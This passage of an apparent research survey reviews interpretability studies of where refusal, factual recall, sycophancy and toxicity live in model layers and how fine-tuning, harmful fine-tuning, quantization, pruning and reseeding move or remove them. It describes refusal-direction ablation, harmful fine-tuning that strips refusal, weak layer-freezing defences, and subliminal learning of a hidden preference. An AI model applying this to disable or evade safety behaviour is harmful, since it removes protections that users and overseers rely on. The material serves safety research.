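In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) compared how Gemma-2-9B, a 42-layer model, refuses harmful requests with how it refuses to reveal its system prompt. They removed 250 sparse-autoencoder features linked to harmful requests at three layers and had another model rate Gemma's compliance from 0 to 5. The removal raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.05 at layer 9, 0.85 at layer 20 and 0.75 at layer 31. At layer 31, it also raised compliance with requests for the system prompt by 0.65 and turned some first-person refusals into warnings such as "This is a dangerous request".

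Khindkar and Povarova suggest that layer 31 has more to do with the wording of refusals than with the category of the request. This is tentative because it rests on only 10 to 20 test prompts per category, but it fits the other evidence that upper layers affect how a refusal sounds.

### How much of the disagreement comes from the test

All five tests in the opening table cover Llama-3-8B or the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, both with 32 layers. The safety layers are 6–12, and the best transplant block is 8–11. Arditi and colleagues took their direction from layer 12, and switching off safety neurons broke refusal by the sixteenth layer. Foo and Lee's test gave layer 20 in DeSTA2.5, which uses an unmodified Llama-3.1 language model. Layer 20 is 11 layers after the middle of the safety layers, even though the language models are almost the same.

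The gaps are somewhat smaller when the test stays the same and the model changes. On the scale of a 32-layer model, the layers reported by Foo and Lee span about five, and the midpoints of the safety-layer ranges span about six. Among the five models with 6 to 8 billion parameters that Arditi and colleagues studied, the source layers span eight. These comparisons are rough because the tests don't all measure a peak, but the choice of test seems to matter at least as much as the choice of model.

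The order of the results on Llama also makes sense if refusal develops over many layers. The model first has to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, which is what the search for safety layers measures. Safety training can strengthen the resulting signal in nearby MLPs, where a transplant would detect it. Removing a direction at a single layer has the most effect at later layers, where few layers remain that could restore it. These tests could all be detecting parts of one process between about layer 6 and layer 20.

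Mixing harmful requests with unanswerable questions is probably less of a problem in the lower half of the network, where the refusal directions for the two are most alike, than in the upper layers. There the directions diverge, and a test can easily pick up the opening words of a reply instead of the decision to refuse.

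## What fine-tuning moves and what it leaves in place

A fine-tuned model starts from the original model's weights, so a behaviour's location is more likely to survive fine-tuning than a change of model family. That likelihood may differ between behaviours, but separate studies of single behaviours can't show this because they also use different models. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), Du, Li and colleagues compared four behaviours in the same set of models: the pretrained base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, the developers' chat versions, and intermediate versions fine-tuned only on example replies.

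### Facts, truth and confidence

To locate facts, Du and colleagues used pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France", which the model had to label TRUE or FALSE. They copied one activation at a time from the true statement's run into the false one's and measured how far the answer moved towards TRUE. Repeating this for every layer and token gave a map of where the information matters. The base and chat models' maps correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements, in both model families.

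These correlations make the match look closer than it is. Before comparing the maps, Du and colleagues set every effect in the lower half of the range to zero. Patching mattered at only three places in the sentence (the subject, the object and the last token), so many entries are zero in both maps and agree automatically. Individual entries still differed by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The result supports "roughly the same place", which fits the one-layer shift that Kwon and colleagues found in Llama. It is not evidence about Qwen3, where the best range they found moved by six layers.

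Du and colleagues also patched activations between the base model and the later version. Activations from the base model almost always worked in the later version, but the reverse often failed. They concluded that fine-tuning keeps the old way of representing facts and adds new ways.

The direction for truth carried over even better. Du and colleagues computed it as the difference between the model's mean activations on true and false statements, at layer 12 in Llama and layer 13 in Mistral. A probe built from the base Llama's direction classified statements in the chat model with 81 to 99 per cent accuracy, within four points of the chat model's own probe on each of six datasets. Adding the base direction also flipped the chat model's answers about as well as adding the chat model's own direction. Because they used the same layer in both versions, these results don't show whether the best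 layer moved.

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports a similar result for individual attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B. It examines ten early and ten late heads involved when the model gives in to a user's stated opinion. The base and chat models shared seven of the early heads and nine of the late ones, whereas two random sets of ten from half of the model's 1,024 heads would share 0.2 heads on average. Fine-tuning strengthened the components that carry the user's opinion and barely changed those that retrieve the answer.

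Du and colleagues studied "entropy neurons" in the last layer, which make the model more or less sure of its prediction without changing which token ranks first. They picked ten per model, and eight to ten were the same before and after fine-tuning. They concluded that these neurons can't explain why chat models differ from base models in confidence. But they identified and compared the neurons only by their output weights. The toxic neurons in GPT-2 Medium also kept their output weights after DPO but fired less, and fine-tuning could likewise have changed how much the entropy neurons fire.

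### Refusal: the same layer, a different direction

Du and colleagues added a small Qwen model and Gemma-2-9B for the refusal tests. Like Arditi and colleagues, they searched each model for the layer and token that gave the most effective refusal direction. They found it at the same layer before and after fine-tuning in all three models (layer 11 in Llama, 13 in Qwen and 23 in Gemma). If each search picked at random from just ten plausible layers, all three models would match one time in a thousand.

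In Llama, however, the base model's direction at those layers had a very low cosine similarity with the chat model's. Du and colleagues then removed each direction from the chat models while the models responded to harmful requests, and added it while they responded to harmless ones.

| Chat model | Refusal of harmful requests | Own direction removed | Base direction removed | Harmless requests, own direction added | Harmless requests, base direction added |
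|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 1% | 95% | 100% | 8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98% | 0% | 87% | 75% | 9% |
| Qwen-1.5-0.5B | 85% | 4% | 13% | 68% | 27% |

In Llama and Gemma, the base direction had little effect in either test. Du and colleagues say the same of Qwen, but removing the base direction from Qwen eliminated most refusals, so part of the direction must have carried over.

It isn't clear that fine-tuning moved an existing refusal direction in Llama. The base model refused only 21 per cent of harmful requests, and removing its own refusal direction lowered this only to 17 per cent, so there may have been little to move. The prompts also differed, which could explain some of the angle between the base and chat models' directions. The base model saw a plain "User" and "Assistant" layout, while the chat model saw its official chat format. The search also took the direction from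 the fourth-to-last token in one model and the last token in the other.

### Comparing models on the same input

Prompt format can make a behaviour appear to move. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, compared 18 pairs of base and chat models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They computed a refusal margin, much like Foo and Lee's, from the running sum after each component to measure how much that component pushed the model towards refusing. They then compared the push on harmful and harmless prompts.

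The total push from the MLPs was larger in the chat model in all 18 pairs. It also seemed to shift to later layers, with the last quarter of the layers contributing a median of 23 per cent of the positive push in the base models and 64 per cent in the chat models. But the chat models were again prompted in their chat format, and the base models weren't.

Weng and colleagues then gave both versions identical text in six of the pairs. The total push was still larger in all six chat models, but the share from the last quarter of the layers rose in only two. In Llama-3.1-8B that share fell slightly, from 25 to 23 per cent, and the strongest MLP moved from a relative depth of 0.74 to 0.58. Fine-tuning reliably strengthens the MLPs' contribution to refusal, but the shift toward later layers depends on the prompt's format.

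With identical input, the direction that separates harmful from safe prompts also changes less than the refusal direction did in Llama. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) measured it in four base models and two successors of each, a chat model and a DeepSeek R1-Distill model. The direction turned by 17 to 35 degrees (cosines of 0.96 to 0.82). In the DeepSeek models, directions for 38 distinctions unrelated to safety turned by similar amounts, so the change was not specific to safety.

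Tsatsos used plain text with no chat format, so the models weren't necessarily about to reply. This setup is better for detecting whether a prompt is harmful than whether the model will refuse it, which could explain much of the difference from Du and colleagues' result.

The training method also affects where refusal ends up. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), Nguyen, Dras and Naseem used three methods to train the same three base models to refuse: imitating example replies, imitating replies that first reason about safety, and preference training. Each method produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from those of the other two methods. In all three models, the reasoning method's direction differed most from the other two.

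The components differed too. In Llama-3.1-8B, the component with the largest effect was an attention head in layer 30 after plain imitation but the MLP in layer 31 after training with reasoning. Some of these differences may be noise. When Nguyen and colleagues resampled the prompts, the component rankings had average correlations between 0.39 and 0.93, with the lowest values in Gemma.

A model can also lose its original refusal direction and refuse more than before. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) finds that this direction drifts during ordinary instruction tuning in three models, fastest at the start, and suggests that the drift makes them less safe. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, tested that link by fine-tuning Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three harmless tasks in a row while mixing in safety examples. For the safety examples,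 they trained the model either on written responses, including refusals, or to match the original model's output scores.

On Mistral, training on written responses cut the rate of harmful answers by an average of 51.1 percentage points relative to the original model, but raised refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous by 53.4 points. Training to match the original scores changed these rates by only 5.4 and 5.1 points, respectively. The model trained on written responses refused more, and its refusal direction had also turned further from the original.

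After Llama was trained on written responses, its refusal largely persisted when Ruellan and Benavides-Prado removed the refusal direction, even though they had recomputed that direction in the fine-tuned model. But they always computed it at layer 12 and at the same token, so a search across other layers and tokens might have found a more effective direction.

### What remains when refusal is gone

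The fine-tuning in these studies was meant to make models more useful or safer. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee and colleagues instead studied fine-tuning on harmful examples, which removes refusal. They used six chat models from four families (Llama, OLMo, Qwen and Yi), with three seeds each. The models refused 91 to 100 per cent of harmful requests before fine-tuning and at most 6 per cent after the highest dose of harmful data.

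Probes trained on the original models could still tell harmful prompts from harmless ones after the models had stopped refusing, with an AUROC of 0.750 to 0.995. Some of this score reflects vocabulary, since a classifier given only the words of the prompts reached about 0.84. In Weng and colleagues' 18 pairs of base and chat models, harmfulness was on the whole no easier to read in the chat models than in the base models. This also supports the earlier finding that the distinction between harmful and harmless prompts mostly predates safety training.

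AUROC measures only how well the probe ranks prompts, so it also misses shifts in the scores that matter in practice, when the probe uses a fixed cut-off. Suppose the original model's harmful prompts score 2 on the probe, its harmless prompts score −2, and the probe classifies anything above 0 as harmful. If fine-tuning lowers every score by 3, the harmful prompts score −1 and the harmless ones −5. The ranking is still perfect, so AUROC doesn't change, but the probe now classifies everything as harmless. Something like this happened in most of Lee and colleagues' tests. With the old cut-off, accuracy was 60 per cent or less in 49 of 72 combinations of model, layer and seed, where guessing would give 50.

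The direction behind the distinction can also turn a long way. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports an average turn of 54.4 degrees after harmful fine-tuning, while the probability of opening with a refusal fell from between 0.52 and 0.92 to at most 0.07. The probes' good ranking is compatible with this turn, because a vector turned that far still has 58 per cent of its length along the old direction, which may be enough to keep most prompts in order.

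### Where restoring the original brings refusal back

To find where the damage takes effect, Lee and colleagues ran each original model and its damaged version on the same tokens. At one layer, they replaced the damaged model's whole activation with the original's, for the prompt and for every token of the reply. The layers above kept their damaged weights. If the model refuses again, those layers can still turn the original model's activation into a refusal.

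Refusal came back abruptly. In Llama-3.1-8B, the refusal rate was at most 5 per cent after restoring layer 12, between 77 and 91 per cent after restoring layer 15, and at least 90 per cent after restoring layer 18. Lee and colleagues define the transition depth as the lowest measured layer whose restoration brings refusal to half the rate reached by restoring the last layer.

When the restored activation came from a harmless prompt, the refusal rate never exceeded 10 per cent. In the middle layers, an activation from a different harmful prompt brought back about half of the refusals. The restored activation must therefore carry some information about the request, and merely inserting an activation from another prompt isn't enough to trigger a refusal.

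The transition depth was fairly stable for a given model. In the Llama runs above, it was layer 15 for all three seeds, and it stayed there when Lee and colleagues set the threshold at a quarter or three-quarters instead of half. A separate set of Llama runs at the same dose averaged layer 17, with a standard deviation of about 3.5 layers, though these runs tested only every third layer or so. Higher doses of harmful data moved the transition to later layers, from layer 12 at the lowest dose to layer 17 at the highest, but the average didn't change between the two highest doses in any of the six models.

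The transition depth varied much more across models, from a relative depth of 0.47 in Tulu-3-8B, another descendant of Llama-3.1-8B, to 0.81 in Yi-1.5-9B. It also doesn't match where the original model produces its refusals. Lee and colleagues used ablation in four of the original models to find the last layer that writes the refusal direction, and that layer was above the transition depth in two models and below it in the other two.

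Restoring layer 15 also undoes the damage in every layer below it. The result suggests that the damage that caused the loss of refusal is somewhere in layers 0 to 15, and that the changes in higher layers don't prevent refusal on their own. If so, refusal should survive fine-tuning that can't change the lower layers.

### Freezing the layers below the transition

Lee and colleagues froze every layer up to about the transition depth and repeated the harmful fine-tuning on the layers above. At the highest dose, the prediction failed in all six models.

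| Model | Layers in model | Layers frozen | Refusal, original | Refusal, fine-tuned with freeze | Transition without freeze | Transition with freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 0–17 | 92–96% | 0–1% | 15 | 27–28 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 32 | 0–15 | 99–100% | 0–3% | 15 | 17 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32 | 0–16 | 99–100% | 0–2% | 15–18 | 18 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 40 | 0–20 | 99–100% | 0–1% | 19 | 22–23 |
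| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 0–31 | 97–99% | 0% | 31 | 35–40 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 48 | 0–39 | 91–93% | 0–1% | 36–40 | 43 |

Freezing layers guarantees some of the upward move in the last column. The frozen layers are identical in the original and damaged models, so restoring them changes nothing and the transition can only appear above the boundary. In five of the models it appeared two to nine layers above it, and in OLMo-2-7B the new value is within the range seen without a freeze.

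The Llama result is harder to dismiss because the shift was much larger than any produced by changing the seed or dose. Restoring layers 18, 21 or 24 brought back almost no refusals, and the transition came ten layers above the boundary. But when Lee and colleagues froze only layers 0 to 5, the transition stayed at layer 15 for all three seeds. Fine-tuning therefore seems to damage the same region when those layers are trainable, and much higher layers when they are frozen. Lee and colleagues ran the full series of boundaries only on Llama, and all the harmful data in the study came from one source.

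In these experiments, the damage moved to layers above the frozen ones. The frozen layers still compute exactly what they did in the original model, including anything they contribute to refusal, but changes in later layers can cancel that contribution or leave it unused.

An automatic safety classifier rated 89 to 95 per cent of OLMo-2-13B's responses unsafe after unrestricted fine-tuning, but only 23 to 63 per cent when the lower layers were frozen. Freezing the same number of layers at the top made almost no difference. Many of the safer responses repeated the request and then called it illegal or unethical, which doesn't count as an explicit refusal. In Llama, freezing the lower layers only reduced the share rated unsafe from 94–98 per cent to 89–92 per cent.

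The two OLMo models also continued to refuse most harmful requests when Lee and colleagues froze everything except the last layer. OLMo-2-7B refused 66 to 73 per cent of them and OLMo-2-13B at least 90 per cent, while the other four models refused 13 per cent or less.

Lee and colleagues chose these boundaries themselves, so they also tested the "safety layers" that Li, Yao and colleagues had proposed freezing. As a control, they froze the same number of layers higher in the model.

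| Model | Safety layers | Refusal, original | Refusal with safety layers frozen | Refusal with higher layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 6–12 | 98–100% | 0–1% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 6–14 | 99–100% | 0–10% | 5–14% |
| Gemma-2B | 6–11 | 93–97% | 12–19% | 4–15% |
| Phi-3-mini | 11–15 | 99–100% | 1–5% | 0–3% |

The safety layers did not protect refusal clearly better than the control in any of the four models, and in Llama-2 the control did slightly better. This doesn't refute the original result, because Li, Yao and colleagues had tested their method against ordinary instruction data and backdoor data (which teaches a model to misbehave when the input contains a trigger). Their layers may help against the milder loss of refusal that such data causes, but they don't protect a model from training that targets refusal directly.

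### When freezing works

Freezing worked much better when there was little harmful data. At the low doses Lee and colleagues compared, unrestricted fine-tuning still removed most refusals, but the freeze kept refusal at 91 to 96 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B and 95 to 98 per cent in OLMo-2-7B. Freezing the same number of upper layers kept it at only 16 to 24 per cent in Llama and 30 to 50 per cent in OLMo. The choice of layers clearly mattered, so the transition depth reflects something real about how fine-tuning removes refusal.

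The advantage was smaller in Tulu (21 to 52 per cent, compared with at most 5 per cent for the upper layers) and in Qwen (33 to 60 per cent, compared with 26 to 35). In Yi, freezing either end worked about equally well, which suggests that the number of frozen layers mattered there more than their position. The comparison was uninformative for OLMo-2-13B, because low doses didn't remove its refusal even without freezing.

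A company that fine-tunes models for customers is more likely to encounter a useful dataset containing some harmful examples than a purely harmful one. Lee and colleagues simulated the mixed case on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Harmful share of the data | Refusal, no freeze | Refusal, layers 0–17 frozen | Refusal, same number of upper layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0–10% | 74–92% | 2–6% |
| 15% | 0–2% | 8–14% | 0–2% |
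| 35% | 0–2% | 0–4% | 0–2% |

The frozen model still learned the useful task at all three levels, though slightly less well than the unrestricted one. Changing the lower layers may be the easiest way to remove refusal, so that when they are frozen, a little harmful data isn't enough to remove it through the other layers but a larger amount is. Freezing could protect a customer whose data is accidentally 5 per cent harmful, but the protection had mostly failed by 15 per cent, and anyone who wants to remove refusal can use more harmful data.

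## Quantization and pruning

Unlike fine-tuning, quantization and pruning are meant to make a model smaller, for example so that it fits on a laptop or phone, without changing how it behaves. Both leave the model with the same layers, so a behaviour has a good chance of staying in the layers where it was found. In most of the evidence on quantization it does stay there, but the behaviour itself sometimes changes.

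### Why rounding can leave a direction intact

Rounding moves some weights up and others down, so the errors partly cancel. Suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs of size 1, and rounding changes each weight by 0.01. If all the errors had the same sign, the sum would be off by 10. With random signs, it is typically off by about 0.01 × √1,000, or 0.3.

Computing a direction as a difference in means removes more of the error. Averaging over 128 prompts shrinks errors that vary randomly from prompt to prompt by a factor of about 11 (√128), and errors that affect harmful and harmless prompts equally disappear in the subtraction. Some error remains, because every prompt passes through the same rounded weights. If rounding turns a weight matrix W into W + E, and d is the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts at its input, the difference at its output becomes

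(W + E)d = Wd + Ed

and using more prompts doesn't remove Ed. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, measured the rounding error of a standard 4-bit method in two models with about 3 billion parameters. In a typical matrix, E was about 9 per cent as large as W. If Ed is also 9 per cent as long as Wd and at right angles to it, the old and new directions have a cosine similarity of 0.996. Errors can build up over many layers, but each matrix turns the direction very little.

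Pruning sets weights to zero, so the error in each pruned weight is as large as the weight itself. If the weights follow a bell curve, pruning the half closest to zero produces an error about 27 per cent as large as W, three times the error from 4-bit rounding. Rounding to 8 bits uses steps about 16 times finer than rounding to 4 bits, so pruning half the weights disturbs a model tens of times more than 8-bit rounding, although both save about half the memory.

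### The refusal direction in two compressed models

Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, compressed the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B and repeated Arditi and colleagues' search for the best refusal direction. They used two 8-bit methods, LLM.int8() and AWQ, and two pruning methods, magnitude pruning and Wanda, which each deleted half the weights. Magnitude pruning deletes the smallest weights. Wanda also factors in the typical size of each weight's input, measured on sample text.

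| Model | Compression | Layer, before and after | Token position | Cosine with original direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | LLM.int8() | 14, 14 | Same | 0.996 |
| Llama-2-7B | AWQ | 14, 14 | Same | 0.996 |
| Llama-2-7B | Wanda, general text | 14, 14 | Moved | 0.539 |
| Llama-2-7B | Wanda, safety text | 14, 12 | Moved | 0.351 |
| Llama-2-7B | Magnitude pruning | 14, 12 | Moved | 0.337 |
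| Llama-3-8B | LLM.int8() | 12, 12 | Same | 0.990 |
| Llama-3-8B | AWQ | 12, 12 | Same | 0.994 |
| Llama-3-8B | Wanda, general text | 12, 12 | Same | 0.902 |
| Llama-3-8B | Wanda, safety text | 12, 13 | Unclear | 0.732 |

(The token position in the last row is unclear because the paper gives two different starting positions for the original Llama-3.)

The best direction stayed at the same layer and token under both 8-bit methods, but usually moved under pruning. The low cosines for pruned Llama-2 exaggerate how far the direction turned, because they compare directions taken at different tokens. In the Llama-3 case where pruning changed neither the layer nor the token, the cosine was 0.902. These results come from only two models, both from the Llama family, and may not hold for others.

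Chhabra and Khalili argue that the shift in direction explains why pruned models are less safe than quantized ones. Their figures for Llama-2 fit this poorly. Magnitude pruning and Wanda with safety text changed the direction about equally (cosines of 0.337 and 0.351), but the magnitude-pruned model complied with 60 per cent of plain harmful requests and the Wanda model with 17 per cent, compared with 16 per cent for the original. They didn't measure compliance in the quantized models and relied on earlier work for the claim that those stay safe.

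The original direction still had some effect after pruning. When Chhabra and Khalili strengthened it in the weights of one layer, the three pruned versions of Llama-2 complied with plain harmful requests 17 to 41 per cent less often than before.

### Other directions, other families

Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, computed steering directions for sentiment and reasoning length in Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They then quantized the models and recomputed each direction from the same prompts. The cosine similarity between the original full-precision directions and the recomputed ones was 0.989 to 0.998 at 8 bits and 0.945 to 0.990 at 4 bits. At 4 bits, Llama's directions changed most (0.945 to 0.962, a turn of up to 19 degrees) and Gemma's least (0.988 to 0.990, about 8 degrees).

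The study measured one preset layer per model, about halfway up, so the result doesn't show whether the best layer moved. It also dropped refusal from the behaviours it covered. But the comparison does show that a model can change even when its direction stays stable. At 4 bits, Mistral's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 54.5 to 36.5 per cent before any steering. Llama, whose directions turned most, lost only about two points.

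*Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) estimated which words each layer's activation makes the model more likely to use later, and counted safety words such as "illegal" and "cannot" among the top 100. A layer counted as important if this number separated dangerous prompts from harmless ones with an AUROC above 0.7 or below 0.3. This test identifies layers where the information is readable, but doesn't show whether the model needs those layers.

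In five of six models, the sets of important layers at full precision and at 4 bits had a Jaccard index of 0.90 or more. In Qwen3-4B, for example, the number of important layers rose from 18 to 20 of 35, and two random sets of those sizes would have an index of about 0.37. The sixth model, a Qwen model whose refusal direction had already been removed, had only two important layers, and both changed.

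The layers for compliance words, such as "sure" and "step", were less stable, with indices from 0 to 0.90, but several of these sets of layers were tiny. Qwen3-1.7B had only one compliance layer, so losing it brought the index to 0. At 4 bits, the same model kept all 12 of its safety layers, but the signal for safety words weakened, with overall AUROC falling from 0.895 to 0.854.

### Facts and toxicity

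In *Through a Compressed Lens*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested factual knowledge in Llama-3-8B and two Qwen2.5 models quantized to 8 and 4 bits. They scored each neuron by how much it raised the log-probability of the right answer, and set the threshold at the score reached by the top 300 MLP neurons in the original model. Fewer neurons reached this threshold after quantization, with the clearest losses in the last layers. The neurons' total contribution fell most in the final two layers of Qwen2.5-7B. In Llama, it fell in the middle-to-late layers and rose in the final ones.

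These results don't show that the early site for factual recall is unaffected by rounding. The score favours neurons that write the answer directly, so an early MLP that looks up a fact for later layers to use may score low. Another of their tests measured recall of intermediate answers, such as France when a model is asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. In quantized Llama, the score for this recall was lower than normal in the shallow layers and higher in the deeper ones, which hints that quantization may disrupt early recall. Running the same causal trace before and after quantization would show whether recall had moved.

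The evidence on toxicity is limited to the counts of toxic responses and silent neurons described earlier. The toxic value vectors should survive 4-bit rounding well, because they are rows or columns of weight matrices and an error of 9 per cent barely changes their direction. The effect of DPO may be more fragile, because shifting about half the neurons by 1 per cent each was enough to match it, and rounding errors could be larger than that. However, random errors wouldn't all push towards toxicity.

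### The same direction, far fewer refusals

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared quantized versions of six small models from four families. In 11 versions made with AWQ or GPTQ, both 4-bit methods, the refusal direction kept a cosine similarity above 0.97 with the original, but the refusal rate often collapsed. In Llama-3.2-1B, it fell by 62 percentage points under AWQ and 68 under GPTQ, although the text-quality score improved. In Mistral-7B, it fell by 16 and 12 points. When a language model judged the replies instead, the largest change in any version was 57 points.

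The cosine didn't distinguish the versions that had become dangerous from the others. Neurons that responded differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons, but this was equally true of versions that still refused.

A uniform shift could explain why refusal collapses even though its direction barely changes. A similar shift made probes with a fixed cut-off fail after harmful fine-tuning. If rounding lowers every prompt's score along the refusal direction by the same amount, harmful prompts can fall below the level at which the model refuses. The direction stays the same because the shift cancels in the subtraction used to compute it. Rounding could also disrupt the later layers that turn the signal into a refusal.

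Quantizing to fewer bits doesn't always change refusal more. Kadadekar's 3-bit versions, made with a different method, changed judged refusal by at most 8 points, and the 2-bit versions by at most 16. The worst 4-bit versions changed it much more. None of these studies measured the refusal direction below 4 bits, so whether it survives at 2 or 3 bits is unknown.

### One preference, two ways of rounding

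Masud and Shefa (2026), in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, found a behaviour that two 4-bit quantization methods shifted in opposite directions. They prompted a Qwen2.5-7B model to love pandas, had it write number sequences, and fine-tuned fresh copies of the model on them. The copies picked up the preference even though the sequences contained no reference to pandas, an effect called subliminal learning. When asked for their favourite animal, they gave "panda" a probability of 53 to 56 per cent, against 17 per cent for copies trained on numbers from a neutral model.

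Rounding with HQQ raised the probability to 61–67 per cent, while rounding with NF4 lowered it to 28–30 per cent. The neutral copies stayed near 17 per cent. The two methods' errors differed in size by only about 4 per cent.

Fine-tuning had also added a direction at layer 14, which Masud and Shefa measured on prompts unrelated to animals. A version of HQQ that also rounded the output layer raised the panda probability by 12 to 16 points, while random noise of the same size lowered it by 1 to 22 points. Both preserved about 90 per cent of the layer-14 direction. Masud and Shefa don't report this measurement for NF4.

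Their most direct evidence comes from rounding to 3 bits only the output layer, which turns activations into word probabilities. This can't affect the activations at layer 14 or any other layer, so every direction inside the model stays the same. The panda probability still fell to 41–42 per cent, while the original Qwen model's hardly changed. Rounding the other layers to 3 bits damaged even the original model's answers, and at 2 bits the model no longer produced valid words, so there was no preference to locate.

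How the model learned the preference also mattered. Copies trained on text that openly praised pandas, with training stopped once the preference was about as strong, stayed at 50 to 53 per cent under both 4-bit methods. But this training also changed the weights by a different amount, which could explain why these copies were stable.

### Is 4-bit rounding more than noise?

A 4-bit version might refuse less simply because any change of that size to the weights reduces refusal. To test this, Kaya computed the real rounding error E for each weight matrix W and built versions of the model with the error reversed (W − E), shuffled within groups of 64 weights, or replaced by random noise of the same size. Two further versions used half and double the real error. If only the size of the error matters, all the versions with full-size errors should refuse less.

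Kaya ran the test on the two models whose behaviour had changed at 4 bits. Qwen2.5-3B received harmful requests along with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, and Llama-3.2-3B received jailbreak prompts, which are worded to get around refusal. The table gives the change in the share of harmful or compliant replies, in percentage points.

| Error added to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
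|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit version | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled, three versions | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Random noise, three versions | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Half the real error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Double the real error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The shuffled and random versions averaged close to zero (+0.4 points in Qwen and −1.1 in Llama). Kaya concluded that each shift depends on the specific pattern of rounding errors and not just on their size. In support of this, the shifts grew steadily as the error was scaled from half to double, and they changed sign when the error was reversed, although neither reversed result was significant on its own.

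This rules out a general tendency for these models to refuse less, or more, whenever their weights are disturbed, but it doesn't show that rounding is inherently worse than noise. Individual fake errors also moved Llama by up to 7.3 points, and Kaya chose these two models because their real 4-bit versions had shifted. With only six fake versions of each model, the real version's shift could be due to chance. Masud and Shefa's results are also consistent with chance, since their shuffled errors left the panda preference at anywhere from 0.2 to 1.6 times its original strength.

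Kaya also checked whether rounding shifts activations along the refusal direction. Such a shift could reduce refusal even if the direction itself doesn't turn, but it can't be the whole explanation. In Qwen, the real error lowered the average score by 0.80 when the model received the start of a compliant reply, as that explanation predicts. But it lowered the score by 1.42 on the jailbreak prompts, where Qwen's behaviour showed no clear change. Across all the versions, lower scores were only weakly associated with more compliance, and in Qwen the association wasn't statistically significant.

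If the refusal direction keeps its layer and its cosine in a quantized model, a researcher can expect to control refusal there in the same way. Chhabra and Khalili could still weaken refusal by removing the direction and induce refusal by adding it. But the quantized model may not refuse as often as the original, which can only be checked by comparing the two models' replies. In Kaya's 8-bit versions, the verdict changed on 3 to 10 per cent of prompts with no significant change in the overall rate, so single replies are a poor guide and the comparison needs hundreds of prompts, all given to both models.

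## Retraining from another seed and changing the model's size

Unlike a quantized or fine-tuned model, a model pretrained from a new seed inherits none of the original's weights. It has the same architecture, but its weights start from different random values, so it has to learn each behaviour again. If the behaviour still ends up in the same layers, something about the architecture, the data or the task must favour them. Otherwise, its location in the original model depended partly on the random seed.

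### Three kinds of seed

Researchers use the word "seed" for three things. A pretraining seed fixes the initial weights and usually the order of the training text. A fine-tuning seed fixes random choices in later training, such as the order of the examples, but every run starts from the same pretrained model. A seed can also determine which prompts a researcher uses to compute a direction or fit a probe, in which case the model doesn't change.

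Studies of refusal and factual recall that vary a seed nearly always vary the one used for fine-tuning or for choosing prompts. The results are mostly stable. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* recomputes a refusal direction 100 times, each from a small sample of prompts, and the resulting directions have an average cosine of 0.96 with a reference direction (the lowest is 0.90). When Nguyen and colleagues resampled their prompts, the cosines stayed above 0.9, except in the early-to-middle layers of their further-trained Qwen3-8B models, where they were 0.7 to 0.8. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado repeated some of their fine-tuning with three seeds, and the rate of harmful answers had a standard deviation of 0.5 to 2.5 percentage points.

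None of this shows what would happen if a developer pretrained the model again. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that earlier work had compared refusal within one pretraining run, or between models of different sizes, architectures or families, but never between pretraining runs on the same data recipe. None of the earlier seed studies it reviews includes a model trained to refuse. The closest, by McCann, compared features and steering vectors in nine small base models but didn't cover refusal. Nobody seems to have compared toxic neurons or causal tracing results for facts across pretraining seeds either. The available evidence is indirect and comes mostly from attention heads in small models.

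### Six versions of GPT-2 Small

The most thorough of these experiments uses the Mary-and-John task from earlier, in which the model has to supply the name that the prompt mentions only once. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, compared OpenAI's original GPT-2 Small with five Stanford models of the same architecture. The five differ only in their seed. All six models choose the right name at least 98.9 per cent of the time.

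He and colleagues paired each prompt with a version that repeats the other name, which changes the right answer. They copied the outputs of a set of attention heads at the last token from one run into the other, and counted a success if the model then preferred the other answer. For each model, they took the 14 heads with the largest individual effects and tested all 16,384 subsets on 2,048 prompt pairs. They also tested every pair among the model's 144 heads.

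The table shows the smallest set of heads that succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. The number before the point is the layer, counted from 0 to 11, and the number after it is the head.

| Model | Smallest sufficient set | Success rate | Best single head |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-2 Small | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 90.5% | 7.2% |
| Seed 21 | 8.4, 10.10 | 96.3% | 42.3% |
| Seed 49 | 8.0, 10.7 | 90.7% | 37.5% |
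| Seed 81 | 8.7, 10.5 | 97.5% | 47.7% |
| Seed 343 | 8.6, 10.0 | 90.5% | 31.4% |
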